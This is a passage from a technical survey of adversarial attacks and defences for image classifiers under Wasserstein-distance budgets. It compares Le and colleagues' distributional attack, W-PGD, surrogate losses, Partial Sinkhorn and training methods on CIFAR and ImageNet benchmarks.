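Kumar and colleagues plotted the curve as a baseline for a classifier protected by random noise, whose accuracy they could guarantee at each budget. The guaranteed accuracy was much higher than the baseline. The conference version of their paper is *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023).

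They label the horizontal axis as an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, because pairing every clean image with its own attacked copy may not be the cheapest transport plan. For photographs the difference is probably tiny. Suppose that no perturbation is longer than s and that any two images with the same label lie at least 2s apart. Pairing one image with another's attacked copy then costs at least 2s − s = s, which is no less than pairing it with its own. No reshuffling saves anything, and the mean perturbation equals the Wasserstein distance exactly. The perturbations that fool an undefended classifier are usually too faint to notice, and two different photographs are rarely that alike, so only near-duplicates could make the bound loose. (Both quantities refer to the finite test set. Applying them to the whole data distribution adds sampling error.)

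Inaccurate distance estimates matter more. In the ten-input example, suppose that the search misses the nearest misclassified point for the input at distance 0.4 and returns one at 0.7. With a total budget of 2.5, the attacker now flips the inputs at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and the one it believes to be at 0.7, for a total of 1.9. The remaining 0.6 is not enough to flip the input at 0.9, so the attacker causes one fewer misclassification even though its rule for choosing inputs was right.

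Both kinds of slack make the undefended classifier look more robust than it is, while the guarantee for the noise-protected classifier is a lower bound on its accuracy. The true gap between the two is therefore at least as wide as the plotted one, up to sampling error.

### The Wasserstein distributional attack

*Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack designed for shared budgets. A 2026 revision, the source of the CIFAR-10 figures quoted earlier, reworked the attack. The revised version first collects candidate positions for each image, then sets how much of the image's probability to move to each candidate.

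The search for candidates starts at a correctly classified image and picks as rivals the labels with the highest scores after the true label. It uses three rivals for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and ten for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). For each rival, it moves away from the image in steps of length ε/4. Each step follows the direction, estimated from the gradient at the current point, that raises the rival's score fastest relative to the true label's. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a step changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With ε = 8/255, that amount is 2/255.

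The walk stops at the first misclassified point, or after 16 steps if it finds none. If it finds one, the boundary lies between that point and the last correctly classified one. The search tests the midpoint and keeps the half that has one correctly classified end and one misclassified end. Eight of these halvings narrow a step of 2/255 to less than 0.01/255. The search returns the misclassified end of the final interval, so the result always causes an error. Of the errors found for the different rivals, it keeps the one closest to the original image.

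Any other attack can supply candidates too. Le and colleagues mention the Carlini-Wagner attack and three later minimum-norm searches (DDN, FAB and FMN), but their comparisons cover five other methods. Two of them, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, use different loss functions in APGD, a standard gradient attack that adjusts its own step size. The other three are the minimum-margin attack of Gao and colleagues (MM); AutoAttack, which runs a fixed series of attacks; and W-PGD, which uses the gradient of a loss to divide a shared budget among inputs. Le and colleagues ran each method at budgets of ε and 4ε. They then shortened the perturbations with 12 rounds of bisection on the straight line between the clean image and each misclassified image, and added the results to the candidates.

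### Dividing the probability among candidates

Suppose the test set has N images and image i carries probability μᵢ, normally 1/N. Its candidates are the image itself, zᵢ, and whatever the searches returned for it. Let w(i, z) be the probability that the attacker moves from image i to candidate z, and let ℓ(z) be 1 if the classifier gets z wrong and 0 otherwise. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{w\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,z} w(i,z)\,\ell(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z w(i,z)=\mu_i\ \text{for every } i,\qquad \sum_{i,z} d(z_i,z)^p\,w(i,z)\le\varepsilon^p.$$

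This is a linear program, because the objective and every constraint are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software can solve it exactly, even with many thousands of unknowns. If the attacker counts only errors, only the nearest wrong candidate for each image matters, and the program reduces to the fractional knapsack problem. Le and colleagues keep the general form because it also works with other losses.

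The worst distribution over these candidates needs at most N + 1 points. Suppose an optimal solution splits two images, each between a candidate that uses less of the budget and one that uses more. The attacker can shift some of the first image's probability towards the candidate that uses more, and enough of the second's towards the one that uses less to keep total budget use the same. The number of errors changes at a constant rate during this shift, so in at least one direction it does not fall. The attacker can continue in that direction until one of the two images has a single candidate. Repeating this process leaves at most one image split between two candidates, while the other N − 1 have one each. The same bound follows from linear programming, because there are N constraints for the images and one for the budget, and some optimal solution has no more positive unknowns than constraints.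 The 2025 version of the attack used up to 2N points.

Under the uniform budget, the program has no shared constraint and instead excludes candidates farther away than ε. Each image can then be treated separately, and N points suffice.

How close the resulting error rate comes to the true worst case depends entirely on the candidates.

### Results on 18 classifiers

Le and colleagues tested ten classifiers for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. All came from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers used to compare defences. They used all 10,000 test images of each CIFAR set and 5,000 ImageNet images, measured perturbations in ℓ∞, and set ε to 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. They examined one ResNet-18 from each data set in most detail. For these three networks, the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks reached, in per cent, was:

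| Data set | ε | No attack | Uniform budget | Order 2 | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.59 | 55.54 | 25.19 | 12.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.45 | 27.68 | 4.09 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.92 | 25.26 | 2.65 | 0.00 |

Flipping every image takes an average budget equal to the mean of r(x), so if accuracy is zero under an average budget of ε, this mean is at most ε. For the CIFAR-100 network, ε is 8/255. The mean includes the 34.55 per cent of images that the network already gets wrong without an attack, for which r(x) is zero, so the mean over the remaining images is at most 8/255 divided by 0.6545, or about 12/255. The same calculation for the ImageNet network gives a little under 8/255.

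These ceilings are compatible with a respectable score in the usual test. The CIFAR-100 network still classified 27.68 per cent of the images correctly under the strongest uniform attack at 8/255. Many of its images apparently lie further than 8/255 from an error, but the nearer ones need so little perturbation that the attacker can get every image misclassified within the shared budget. The 12.89 per cent of images still classified correctly on CIFAR-10 don't prove that the mean distance there exceeds 8/255, because a better search might have flipped them with the same budget.

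W-PGD supplied the candidates that produced the two zeros. Le and colleagues' own search left 2.03 and 1.30 per cent on those networks, probably because its sixteen steps of ε/4 can move an image no further than 4ε. The search treats an image with no error on that path as impossible to flip, even when the attacker has budget to spare. W-PGD has an average budget of 4ε but can move a single image further.

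On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the search probably reached far enough. The images that the attack newly flipped needed perturbations of at most about 11/255 on average. If their distances are spread evenly from zero up to the threshold, the threshold is at most twice that, or about 22/255, which is within the search's limit of 32/255.

The averages over all the classifiers for each data set show how much the choice of search matters. The linear program and the budget are the same in every column, and only the source of the candidates differs:

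| Data set and budget | Le and colleagues' search | MM | W-PGD | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average | 17.97 | 22.43 | 21.67 | 25.17 | 28.74 |
| CIFAR-10, order 2 | 29.52 | 36.91 | 33.63 | 40.41 | 43.40 |
| CIFAR-100, average | 2.80 | 2.43 | 3.87 | 6.16 | 8.47 |
| CIFAR-100, order 2 | 9.08 | 13.53 | 14.21 | 20.63 | 23.11 |
| ImageNet, average | 8.84 | 11.42 | 13.53 | 13.47 | 15.74 |
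| ImageNet, order 2 | 17.71 | 24.49 | 25.06 | 28.26 | 30.71 |

Their search gave the lowest mean accuracy in five of the six rows. At order 2, it beat the best alternative by 4 to 7 percentage points. Its mean running time on one H100 graphics processor was 21 minutes for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 48 minutes for an ImageNet one, compared with 25 and 19 minutes for MM.

One of the ten CIFAR-10 classifiers was an ordinary network not trained to resist attacks. It classified 94.78 per cent of clean images correctly, but none under attack with any of the three budgets. An average budget has no measurable advantage against such a network at 8/255, because a uniform attack already makes it misclassify every image. Differences between the budgets only become visible at much smaller values of ε or on networks with some resistance.

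### What bisection contributes

Le and colleagues repeated the comparison without the bisected candidates for MM, W-PGD and the two versions of APGD. Under the average budget at order 2, including these candidates lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 points, depending on the attack and the data set. Under the uniform budget, it changed mean accuracy by at most 0.03 points for three of the four attacks and by 1 to 2 points for W-PGD.

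A rough calculation shows how the effect can be so large. Under the uniform budget, APGD-CE newly flipped 26.2 per cent of the images on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Suppose every error it returned lay exactly at its limit, ε in one run and 4ε in the other. The first 26.2 per cent would then use 0.262ε of the average budget. The remaining 0.738ε would cover another 18.4 per cent at 4ε each, and accuracy would stop falling at about 40 per cent. With bisection, the measured accuracy was 19.97 per cent. Many of the flipped images had errors much closer than the attack's limit, and without bisection each of them would have used the full ε or 4ε.

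Bisection searches along one straight line for a point where the classification switches from right to wrong. If the line crosses the decision boundary several times, bisection may find a crossing that isn't the nearest to the input.

### Why AutoAttack is strongest only under the uniform budget

Under the uniform budget, AutoAttack reduced accuracy the most on all three ResNet-18 networks. On CIFAR-10, it brought accuracy 3 points lower than Le and colleagues' search did. When the attacker could share the budget across inputs, Le and colleagues' search was stronger. It reduced accuracy to 25.19 per cent at order 2, compared with 34.96 per cent for AutoAttack, and to 12.89 per cent under the average budget, compared with 18.93 per cent for AutoAttack.

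Under a uniform budget, all that matters for each image is whether some perturbation within ε causes an error. AutoAttack suits this setting because it runs several different attacks and needs only one to succeed. An error at 7.9/255 counts as much as one at 1/255. Under an average budget, the larger perturbation uses almost eight times as much of the budget, so an attack that doesn't minimize perturbation size wastes part of the budget each time it succeeds.

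Bisection removes only part of that waste, because it shortens a perturbation without changing its direction. If the decision boundary is flat, a perturbation at 60 degrees to the shortest direction must be twice the minimum Euclidean length to reach it, and bisection can't reduce that length further. Le and colleagues' search starts at the clean image, corrects its direction at every step and stops as soon as it reaches a misclassified point. It is more likely to find a short perturbation, but it tries only a few paths, so it misses some errors within ε that AutoAttack finds.

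AutoAttack took 104 minutes on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, while Le and colleagues' search took 4 minutes. Because AutoAttack was so slow, they ran it on only three of the 18 classifiers. For the other 15, the lowest accuracies under the uniform budget come from weaker attacks and are probably somewhat too high.

### Comparing networks

Six of the CIFAR-10 classifiers are large networks trained to resist attacks. Bartoldson, Cui, Wang, Xu and their respective colleagues published them in 2023 and 2024. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in per cent, that Le and colleagues measured for each. The last two columns compare the fall in accuracy under the average budget with the fall of √(2u) that the small-budget law predicts, where u is the error that the uniform attack added.

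| Network | No attack | Uniform budget | Average budget | Measured fall | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, larger | 93.68 | 73.82 | 28.53 | 65.2 | 63.0 |
| Bartoldson, smaller | 93.11 | 71.72 | 25.74 | 67.4 | 65.4 |
| Wang, larger | 93.25 | 70.84 | 24.87 | 68.4 | 66.9 |
| Cui | 92.16 | 67.84 | 22.12 | 70.0 | 69.7 |
| Wang, smaller | 92.44 | 67.46 | 21.74 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Xu | 93.69 | 65.84 | 27.69 | 66.0 | 74.6 |

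For five of the networks, the law is accurate to within about two points. This supports the law better than the single ResNet-18 did, and it suggests that these networks' distances to misclassification are spread fairly evenly up to two or three times ε. It also means that the average-budget result for these five added little information, because it could have been predicted from the uniform result.

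The Xu network is the exception, ranking last of the six under the uniform budget but second under the average budget. The theory allows such a reversal. The network may have fewer images just beyond ε than the others, or the search may have worked badly on it. Under the uniform budget, Le and colleagues' search left accuracy on this network 6.3 points higher than MM did, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 points on the other five. A search that misses so many errors within ε may also miss errors slightly further out, in which case the network's second place would partly reflect a weak attack. Pooling the candidates from all the searches would help check this with little extra computation, since extra candidates can only lower the measured accuracy.

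Even a pooled result would bound the worst case from only one side. Agreement between the searches would provide limited reassurance, because all five in the table of averages follow gradients and could miss the same nearby error. A single weak search can greatly overstate accuracy. Using APGD-DLR alone, an evaluator would have measured a mean accuracy of 30.71 per cent for the four ImageNet classifiers at order 2, 13 points higher than their accuracy against candidates from a better search.

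## Experiments that divide the budget by the gradient of a loss

In 2023, Bai and colleagues introduced W-PGD, an attack that divides a shared budget without estimating distances. It gives each input a share that depends on how steeply a loss rises around that input. Bai and colleagues believed it was the first attack designed for such budgets. Earlier papers had used Wasserstein balls to motivate training methods, but tested the trained networks with attacks that hold every input to the same limit.

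The attack needs a surrogate loss because the error count has zero slope almost everywhere. The count is 0 until an input crosses the decision boundary and 1 afterwards. The usual surrogate is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. It varies smoothly with the classifier's scores, so an attacker can follow its gradient to increase the loss.

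### How fast the loss can rise

For an input x, let g(x) be the dual norm of the loss gradient, which is the most that the loss can rise per unit of perturbation. A small perturbation of size s(x) in the best direction raises the loss by about g(x)s(x). Under a budget of order p, the attacker therefore wants to solve

$$\max_{s\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}[g(x)\,s(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[s(x)^p]\le\varepsilon^p.$$

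Hölder's inequality gives the answer. Let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1, and write V(ε) for the highest mean loss that the attacker can reach. Then

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx V(0)+\varepsilon\Upsilon,\qquad \Upsilon=\big(\mathbb{E}[g(x)^q]\big)^{1/q},\qquad s(x)=\varepsilon\Big(\frac{g(x)}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}.$$

Bai and colleagues adapt this result from Bartl and colleagues (2021). If the loss has a bounded rate of change, the error in the estimate becomes negligible relative to the budget ε as ε shrinks.

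Υ measures how fast the mean loss rises as the budget grows. Under the uniform budget, q is 1, so Υ is the mean of the gradient norms and every input gets a perturbation of size ε. At order 2, Υ is the root mean square of the gradient norms, and an input with twice the gradient norm gets a perturbation twice as large.

As p approaches 1, the formula gives more and more of the budget to the steepest inputs, and at p = 1 it would give all of it to the single steepest input. With 10,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, that image's pixels would have to change by more than 300 times their whole range. The linear approximation is useless at that distance, so the method requires p above 1. Bai and colleagues ran their experiments at p = 2 and p = ∞ and did not test the average budget itself.

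### The steps of the attack

W-PGD starts from the clean images and repeats the update

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}_\varepsilon\Big(x^t+\alpha\,h(\nabla J(x^t))\,\Big(\frac{g(x^t)}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}\Big).$$

Here J is the loss, α sets the overall step size, and h is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For ℓ∞ perturbations, h is the sign of each component of the gradient, and for ℓ2 perturbations it is the gradient divided by its length. The last factor scales each image's step according to its gradient norm.

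The projection keeps the attack within budget by shrinking all the perturbations by the same factor. In principle, this requires the optimal transport plan between the clean and the attacked images. Finding that plan takes too much computation, so Bai and colleagues pair each image with its own attacked copy.

Two standard attacks are special cases. Under the uniform budget with the ℓ∞ norm, the scaling factor is 1 and every pixel moves up or down by the same amount. One step is then the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015. Repeated steps with projection give projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues used for training in 2018.

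### Choosing a loss that stops at the boundary

Cross-entropy is a poor loss for dividing a shared budget. With two labels, let m be the amount by which the true label's score exceeds the other's. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then the gradient of m times −1/(1 + eᵐ). This multiplier has size 0.88 for a misclassified input with m = −2, 0.38 for a barely correct one with m = 0.5, and 0.007 for a confidently correct one with m = 5. If the gradient of m has the same size at all three, an order-2 attack gives the most perturbation to the input that is already misclassified.

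The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids part of this problem. Write z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ for the three highest scores. For a correctly classified input, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z_y is the true label's score. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes neither this ratio nor its gradient, so a classifier can't hide from the attack by inflating its scores. For a misclassified input, however, DLR continues to rise as the true label's score falls further behind.

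Bai and colleagues therefore set the loss to zero on every misclassified input and call the result rectified DLR. Its gradient is zero there too, so an input that was wrong from the start never moves. An input that flips during the attack stops moving outward, apart from any overshoot in its last step. (The projection may still pull it back across the boundary, after which the attack has to push it out again.)

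They tested the losses on leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, using 50 steps per attack. Each attack took between 1 and 12 hours on one graphics processor. The mean accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Norm and ε | AutoAttack, uniform | Cross-entropy, order 2 | DLR, order 2 | Rectified DLR, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66 | 61.32 | 79.00 | 45.46 |
| ℓ2, 1/2 | 75.78 | 74.62 | 78.69 | 61.69 |

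The true accuracy at order 2 can't be higher than under the uniform budget. But three of the four accuracies measured with the unrectified losses are higher than AutoAttack's, so those attacks were too weak to exploit an uneven budget. With rectified DLR, accuracy fell 12 to 14 points below AutoAttack's. In 2023 this was good evidence that uniform tests miss a weakness, although later attacks found far lower accuracies on some of the same networks.

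### Predicting accuracy without an attack

Bai and colleagues also used Υ to estimate how much accuracy an attack would leave. Let W be the mean loss on misclassified inputs. If an attack could raise the mean loss only by turning correctly classified inputs into typical misclassified ones, the share of accuracy it left would be at least about

$$1-\frac{\varepsilon\Upsilon}{W-V(0)}.$$

For example, if W = 2.5, V(0) = 0.5 and εΥ = 0.4, the formula gives a lower estimate of 80 per cent of the clean accuracy. Computing both this and an upper estimate takes about half a second for 100 images on a ResNet-18, compared with 175 seconds for AutoAttack.

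The supposed lower bound on accuracy ignores errors that are negligible only for very small budgets, so it isn't a certificate. For some networks under a uniform budget of 8/255, it exceeded the accuracy already measured with AutoAttack.

At order 2, the estimate also conflicts with the small-budget law. Under the estimate, the accuracy loss grows in proportion to ε, but if inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary with positive density, the true loss grows like ε^(2/3), which is much larger when ε is small. The derivation assumes that an attack hardly changes the distribution of either correctly classified or misclassified images, and this assumption must fail for such data.

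### Paying for inputs that never flip

Rectified DLR stops the attacker from wasting budget on inputs that are already misclassified, but not on inputs that are too far from the boundary to flip. The ramp loss has a second flat part for such distant inputs. Bai and colleagues did not intend one for rectified DLR because they wanted to perturb distant images more aggressively.

A linear classifier shows how this division can waste the budget. Its score gap has the same gradient everywhere, so an attack that follows the gap treats all correctly classified inputs alike, however far they are from the boundary. Take the ten inputs from the earlier example, with ε = 0.25 at order 2, and suppose that each input stops moving once it reaches the boundary. The attack flips the inputs at distances 0.1 and 0.2, using 0.05 of the total squared budget of 0.625. It divides the remaining 0.575 equally among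 the other seven correct inputs. Each moves by 0.287, just short of the 0.3 that the nearest one needs. The attack uses 92 per cent of its squared budget on inputs that stay correct and ends with three errors, while the threshold attack causes five.

The missing information is the size of the score gap. For a linear classifier, the distance to misclassification is exactly the gap divided by the norm of its gradient. For a neural network, the same ratio is a rough estimate when the boundary is close. An attacker who has computed the gradient could therefore also estimate the distance with almost no extra computation, and apply a cut-off to it.

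Bai and colleagues' own tables allow a comparison with a crude threshold attack, because they also list accuracies under uniform limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that Le and colleagues later attacked, accuracy fell from 84.59 per cent without an attack to 79.25, 72.74 and 55.54 per cent at these limits. An attacker could keep the errors that these uniform attacks found and return every other image unchanged. Even if each error uses the full limit at which it first appeared, the mean squared perturbation, in units of 1/255 squared, is at most

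$$0.0534\times 2^2+0.0651\times 4^2+0.1720\times 8^2\approx 12.3.$$

This corresponds to an order-2 budget of 3.5/255. With a larger budget of 4/255, W-PGD left 64.73 per cent of the images correctly classified, 9 points more than this simple selection. The same calculation for three other networks gives mixed results:

| Network | Budget that selection needs | Accuracy after selection | Accuracy after W-PGD at 4/255 |
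|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | 3.5/255 | 55.54 | 64.73 |
| Gowal (2021), larger | 3.1/255 | 66.11 | 73.27 |
| Rebuffi, larger, with extra data | 3.4/255 | 66.58 | 70.39 |
| Chen (2020), adversarial pre-training | 3.8/255 | 51.56 | 51.23 |

On the Chen network, W-PGD matched the selection, so gradient norms are sometimes a reasonable guide to dividing the budget. On the other three networks, W-PGD did worse than the selection despite having a larger budget. The selection isn't even a good threshold attack, since bisection would shorten many of its perturbations.

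### Reallocating the budget after the search

Le and colleagues measured how much W-PGD gains when a linear program divides the budget among its results. They compared two versions at order 2. The direct version keeps the one attacked copy that W-PGD returns for each image, and the reallocated version chooses from a pool of candidates. Averaged over the networks for each data set, the accuracies in per cent were:

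| Data set | Direct W-PGD | Reallocated W-PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.6 | 33.6 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.2 | 14.2 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet | 35.1 | 25.1 | 10.0 |

Reallocation lowered accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points on the three ResNet-18 networks examined most closely. On the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 46.71 per cent under direct W-PGD to 31.42 per cent. Bai and colleagues reported 46.58 per cent for direct W-PGD on the same network in 2023, so a faulty rerun is unlikely to explain the gap.

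Reallocation alone can't explain it either. Suppose the attacker could choose, for each image, only between the clean version and the copy that direct W-PGD returned. The attack already uses every copy that causes an error. Returning the other images unchanged would free some budget, but the attacker couldn't use it to cause more errors.

The reallocated version could also choose perturbations from the run at 4ε and from bisection. Bisection shrank the perturbations for errors already found, the larger run found errors that needed larger perturbations, and the linear program used the saved budget for those. The 6 to 15 points are therefore the combined effect of the larger pool and the better allocation. Le and colleagues didn't run a test that gave both versions the same searches and varied only the rule for spending the budget, which would have separated the two effects.

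### What a surrogate loss can get wrong

Each loss so far has failed in its own way, which raises the question of whether a better one could avoid the problem. Le and colleagues studied this for comparisons between classifiers. For a given Wasserstein budget, one can rank classifiers by their worst-case error rate or by their worst-case mean loss. Their first theorem states that the two rankings agree for every pair of classifiers, every finite data set and every positive ε exactly when the loss has the form

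$$\ell(y,z)=b_y+a\cdot\mathbf 1\{\text{the scores } z \text{ give an error on label } y\},\qquad a>0.$$

The only losses that qualify are positive multiples of the error count, with an optional offset for each label. The offsets don't matter because an attack can't change labels, so they add the same amount to every classifier's loss. The theorem holds for every order p.

An example with 100 images and two labels shows why the loss has to be constant over all correct answers. Classifier A gives tied scores on one image, which counts as an error, and scores the true label 5 higher than the other label on the remaining 99. Classifier B gets all 100 right, but scores the true label only 0.1 higher. A's mean cross-entropy is 0.014 and B's is 0.644, so A ranks above B by cross-entropy despite its error. To extend such examples to a positive budget, Le and colleagues place the images far apart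 and keep the scores constant in a wide region around each one, so an attack can barely change the comparison.

The second theorem covers how large the disagreement can become. It applies to any loss for which, on some label,

$$\inf_{\text{correct}}\ell\ <\ \inf_{\text{wrong}}\ell\ \le\ \sup_{\text{correct}}\ell.$$

The condition is that the best correct answer has a lower loss than any wrong answer, but an unconvincing correct answer can have about as high a loss as the mildest wrong one. Cross-entropy with K labels meets it, because the loss of a correct answer can be arbitrarily close to 0 or to log K, while the lowest loss of a wrong answer is log 2. The condition also holds for DLR and, with two labels, for the logistic and hinge losses. Under this condition, for every positive ε, there are a data set and two classifiers such that the first classifier has a worst-case error rate as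 close to 100 per cent as desired and the second has one of zero, yet the first has the lower worst-case loss.

A single image is enough to show this at order 1. Let ε = 0.09, and suppose that the first classifier is wrong at only one point, at distance 0.1 from the image. The attacker can move 90 per cent of the image's probability there, so the worst-case error rate is 90 per cent. If the scores are tied at that point and the gap is 5 everywhere else, the worst-case cross-entropy is

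$$0.9\times 0.6931+0.1\times 0.0067\approx 0.625.$$

The second classifier is correct everywhere with a gap of 0.1. The attacker can't cause any errors, but the loss is 0.644. Training that minimized worst-case cross-entropy would choose the classifier with a 90 per cent error rate.

Rectified DLR and the ramp loss also satisfy the condition. Rectified DLR ranges from −1 to almost 0 on correct answers and equals 0 on every wrong answer. The ramp loss satisfying the condition is consistent with Ho-Nguyen and Wright's exact training problem for linear classifiers, because that problem minimizes the mean ramp loss on clean data plus a penalty on the weights, not the worst-case ramp loss over a Wasserstein ball.

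These statements cover all possible classifiers and data sets, including very artificial ones, so they don't show how often trained networks are affected. Le and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other networks on the real test images. One of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy at every order they tested. They also produced a reversal for each of the eight pairs, but only by choosing a data set of one suitable image. Both experiments used the candidates their search had found, so they compared estimates of the worst case, not exact values.

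The same mismatch can also affect an attack on one fixed classifier. With ten labels, a correct answer with nearly equal scores has a cross-entropy close to log 10, or 2.30. A wrong answer can have a loss as low as log 2, or 0.69, if the true label ties with one other label. As Robey and colleagues pointed out in 2024, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy may therefore produce an uncertain correct answer when it could have caused an error. Le and colleagues address this by using surrogate losses only to search for candidates, then counting errors when dividing the budget among them.

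### Partial Sinkhorn

In *Machine learning adversarial attacks using partial Sinkhorn optimization*, Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026) keep a surrogate loss but discourage the attack from wasting budget on misclassified inputs. They treat the attack as a transport problem between the clean data and a new distribution, with a fixed label for each image. Unlike W-PGD, their method addresses order 1, which is the average budget itself.

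They add an entropy term to the transport problem, which favours plans that spread probability over several destinations. Such terms are common in optimal transport because they make the best plan change gradually with the costs, when otherwise a small change in costs can make it jump from one destination to another. Sinkhorn's algorithm, which gives the method its name, solves standard problems of this kind by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the transport plan until they have the right totals.

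The resulting objective is a difference of two convex functions. Such problems can have several local solutions, but a common method improves a candidate solution by repeatedly replacing one of the two functions with a linear approximation. In Bertolace and colleagues' formulation, the objective penalizes attacks that mainly raise the loss of samples that are already misclassified. Rectified DLR prevents the same waste of budget by making the loss flat for those samples. Saving budget on correctly classified inputs that are too far from the decision boundary to flip is a separate problem.

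Le and colleagues cite Partial Sinkhorn but left it out of their comparison. Running it on the same networks with the same ε would show whether its smoother plan is worth the extra computation.

### Training against a shared budget

A network's designers can include the attack in training, so that the network learns from perturbed images. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi did this in 2018 by charging the attacker for movement at a fixed price λ. For each training image x, their method searches for the perturbed image x′ that maximizes

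$$J(x')-\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2,$$

and then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on x′. Each image can move by a different amount, but the images no longer compete for a common budget. The designer sets λ, and the average amount of movement follows from it.

The method is closely related to W-PGD. If the loss is roughly linear near x, moving a distance s increases the penalized loss by g(x)s − λs², which is greatest at s = g(x)/(2λ). The perturbation is therefore proportional to the gradient norm, as in W-PGD at order 2. Setting λ = Υ/(2ε) makes the first steps of the two methods identical. Training this way shares the main weakness of W-PGD, since it also perturbs images that no attack within the budget could flip.

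In 2023 Bai and colleagues proposed two training methods based on Υ, but did not test them. One adds εΥ to the mean loss as a penalty on steep gradients. Υ depends on the whole data set, but training processes small batches, so this method uses the value of Υ from the previous pass through the data. The other method perturbs the training images with a single step of their attack and trains on the results.

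The same group returned to training in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025), which extends an existing method called TRADES. TRADES adds two terms. The first is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and the second measures how far the network's output can change within distance ε of that image:

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x),f(x')).$$

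The constant β sets the balance between accuracy on clean images and stability under attack. The extension replaces the separate limit for each image with a shared budget, which it divides using the same kind of first-order analysis as W-PGD. It fine-tunes an existing network, which takes less computation than training one from scratch.

The group fine-tuned five networks from RobustBench. They reported that accuracy under a shared budget improved, while accuracy under the uniform budget stayed near its original level. The gains were smaller for networks originally trained with 20 to 100 million synthetic images, although fine-tuning on the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images sometimes improved even these.

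They measured accuracy under the shared budget with a 20-step version of W-PGD. Because training and testing divide the budget in nearly the same way, a gain could mean that the network has become harder to attack in general, or only that W-PGD now allocates its budget less well on it. A threshold attack or reallocation would help distinguish these explanations. Reallocation lowered accuracy by as much as 16 points on the networks that Le and colleagues tested.

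### A separate budget for each input

Ding and colleagues' maximum-margin training (2020) comes closer to the theory of the strategic attacker, although they didn't design it for a shared budget. For each correctly classified image, it searches for the nearest error and trains the network to push that error away, up to a chosen distance d. Images that are already farther than d from an error need no more work. In terms of distances, the training reduces the mean of

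$$\max\{0,\ d-r(x)\}$$

over correctly classified images. Misclassified images have r(x) = 0 and would each add a constant d, which gives the training nothing to follow, so the method uses ordinary cross-entropy for them.

Dividing this expression by d gives max{0, 1 − r(x)/d}, which is the attacker's net gain in the earlier formula when each unit of perturbation is counted as 1/d errors. The remaining term in that formula, ε/d, is the same for every classifier. Maximum-margin training with a fixed d therefore lowers an upper bound on the error rate under an average budget, ignoring the special treatment of misclassified images. The bound is exact if d equals the attack threshold for that budget. If d is far from the threshold, training may focus on images that the strategic attacker wouldn't choose.

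The only figures for such a network in Bai and colleagues' tables don't reveal a clear benefit. They cover ℓ2 perturbations with ε = 1/2, where W-PGD at order 2 left these accuracies, in per cent:

| Network | No attack | Uniform budget | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, maximum-margin | 88.02 | 66.09 | 53.47 |
| Engstrom | 90.83 | 69.24 | 57.77 |
| Rice | 88.68 | 67.68 | 56.83 |
| Rony | 89.04 | 66.44 | 51.15 |

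The maximum-margin network ranks third of the four at order 2, ahead of the Rony network, which does slightly better under the uniform budget. The difference is too small to mean much when the attack's result may be off by 10 points or more. Bai and colleagues also omitted an ℓ∞ network by Ding and colleagues from their results because PGD and AutoAttack gave widely different accuracies for it. When ordinary gradient attacks perform so unevenly on a network, W-PGD is unlikely to give a reliable figure either.

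None of the evaluations described here tested these training methods with a threshold attack. Kumar and colleagues applied their threshold attack to an undefended classifier, and Le and colleagues' comparison included no network trained by these methods. Comparing a fine-tuned network with its original version would take only one minimum-norm search per image on each network.

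## Guarantees from randomised classifiers and from certified distances

Attacks can miss errors, so only a certificate can show that a classifier is strong. Under an average budget, a defender can get a certificate by adding random noise to every input, so that no image has a sharp distance at which its predicted class changes. Alternatively, the defender can prove a lower bound on r(x) for each image and use those bounds in the threshold formula.

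### Accuracy as a probability

Kumar and colleagues took the first route. Let h(x, y) be 1 if an ordinary classifier labels x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Their randomised classifier draws a noise vector δ, adds it to the image and returns the ordinary classifier's label for x + δ. Its accuracy on a single image is therefore a probability:

$$\bar h(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta,\,y)\big].$$

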